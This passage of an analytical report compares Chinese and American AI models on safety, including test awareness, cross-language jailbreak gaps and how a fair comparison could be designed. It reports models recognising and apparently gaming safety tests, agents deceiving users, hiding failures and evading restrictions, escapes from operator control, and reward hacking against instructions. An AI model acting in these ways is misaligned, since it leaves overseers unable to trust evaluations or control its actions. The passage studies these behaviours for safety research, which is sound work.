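Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, changed the most. Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost none to close to the level of American models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Neo Research attributes the rise to the models' growing general abilities.

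If that is right, the developer's country hardly mattered. An American finding that did not hold for Chinese models one year held for them the next, once they had caught up. The delay also complicates comparisons of misbehaviour from the period in between. If models behave better when they recognise a test, an American model that recognised most of the tests would look better than a Chinese model that recognised none, even if both behaved the same way in ordinary use. The two are easier to compare now, but both sets of results have become less informative about behaviour outside tests. In Anzen Research's audit, Kimi K3 recognised the tests almost every time, including when it did nothing wrong.

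Chinese researchers have also warned that models may come to understand how test results affect the training of later versions, according to RIA Novosti's *Китайские ученые предупредили об опасности проверки безопасности ИИ-модели* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

Both Chinese and American models also misbehave in other ways. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. AsiaOne adds that, unlike in incidents at American companies, there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control. These studies show that such behaviour exists in Chinese models, but not that it is more common there, because a count of studies is not a rate and American models have been studied far more. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing program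 code from memory after testers told it not to also doesn't show that Chinese models misbehave more often. This is reward hacking, reaching the desired result by breaking the rules, and it is a problem for developers in both countries.

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in both an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It does not appear consistently across models, but nothing so far suggests that Chinese models as a group are more or less prone to it.

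Findings about refusal and giving in to users have broadly carried over to Qwen, though the details differ. Qwen refused less often in low-resource languages, much as Llama did, but how readily it gave in to users' objections varied far more by language.

### What else differs between Chinese and Western models

Unlike leading American companies, leading Chinese companies mostly publish their models' parameters. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude therefore also means comparing an open model with a closed one, and usually a less capable model with a more capable one. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. Among the American models in the safeguards test, Opus 4.6 is therefore a closer match for GLM-5.2 in hacking than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

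In studies that include open Western models, openness often explains more than where a model was developed. In the plain-request test by Lee and colleagues, the five open-weight models that answered more harmful requests in Korean came from three Chinese companies, one American company and one French company. The closed models, all American, became safer in Korean. But Lee and colleagues note that openness does not explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that English was the least safe language for both DeepSeek and Grok, a closed American model.

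Differences in size and age can skew comparisons between Chinese and American models in either direction. In the repetition of MultiJail, Llama 3.1-8B had a large language gap and the Chinese-developed models had none. But the Llama model was much smaller and more than a year older, so the result does not show that Chinese models are safer in Swahili than American ones.

The American GPT-OSS-20B and the Chinese Qwen3.5-27B, the two best models in the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, are the closest to a matched pair. Both are open and similar in size. They had the same low rate of unsafe answers, though they may differ in over-refusal. This is only one pair, but with openness and size roughly equal, no difference in unsafe answers remains between the countries.

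The amount of safety training each model received is the hardest factor to isolate because companies rarely publish it. Z.ai, for example, reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The best available evidence that training matters more than the developer's nationality comes from differences between models from the same company. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is much safer than its earlier Qwen3, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did far better in Yoruba than its Haiku 4.5.

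### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would use several pairs of open models like the pair above, from different companies but similar in size, ability and release date. The testers would run the models on their own servers without outside filters, then test each company's hosted service separately to distinguish filtering from trained refusals. Each model would get the same requests with and without jailbreaks, along with harmless requests and a separate set on politics. The languages would include English, Chinese and some in which neither country's companies have invested much. Native speakers would check the labels, and a panel of judge models from several countries, like the one Lee and colleagues used, would be better than a single judge.

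Even that design has a limit that more prompts can't remove. To learn about countries, researchers have to treat each company as a single observation, however many answers it supplies. If unsafe-answer rates differ between companies in the same country with a standard deviation of *s*, and the test covers *n* companies per country, the margin of error for the difference between the two national averages is about

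1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With a standard deviation of 10 points and five companies per country, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, and somewhat more after correcting for the small number of companies. Adding prompts would not shrink it. The true standard deviation may well be larger, since two Western-developed models, from Anthropic and Mistral, were at opposite ends of the scale in *XL-SafetyBench*. If it were 20 points, reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 31 companies in each country, more than the number that make leading models.

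For most practical purposes, then, comparing specific models in specific configurations will be more useful than comparing countries. An experiment could still isolate the part that developers control. Repeating Krasnodębska and colleagues' safety training on a Qwen model and a Llama model of equal size, with identical training examples, would show whether it has the same effect on both.
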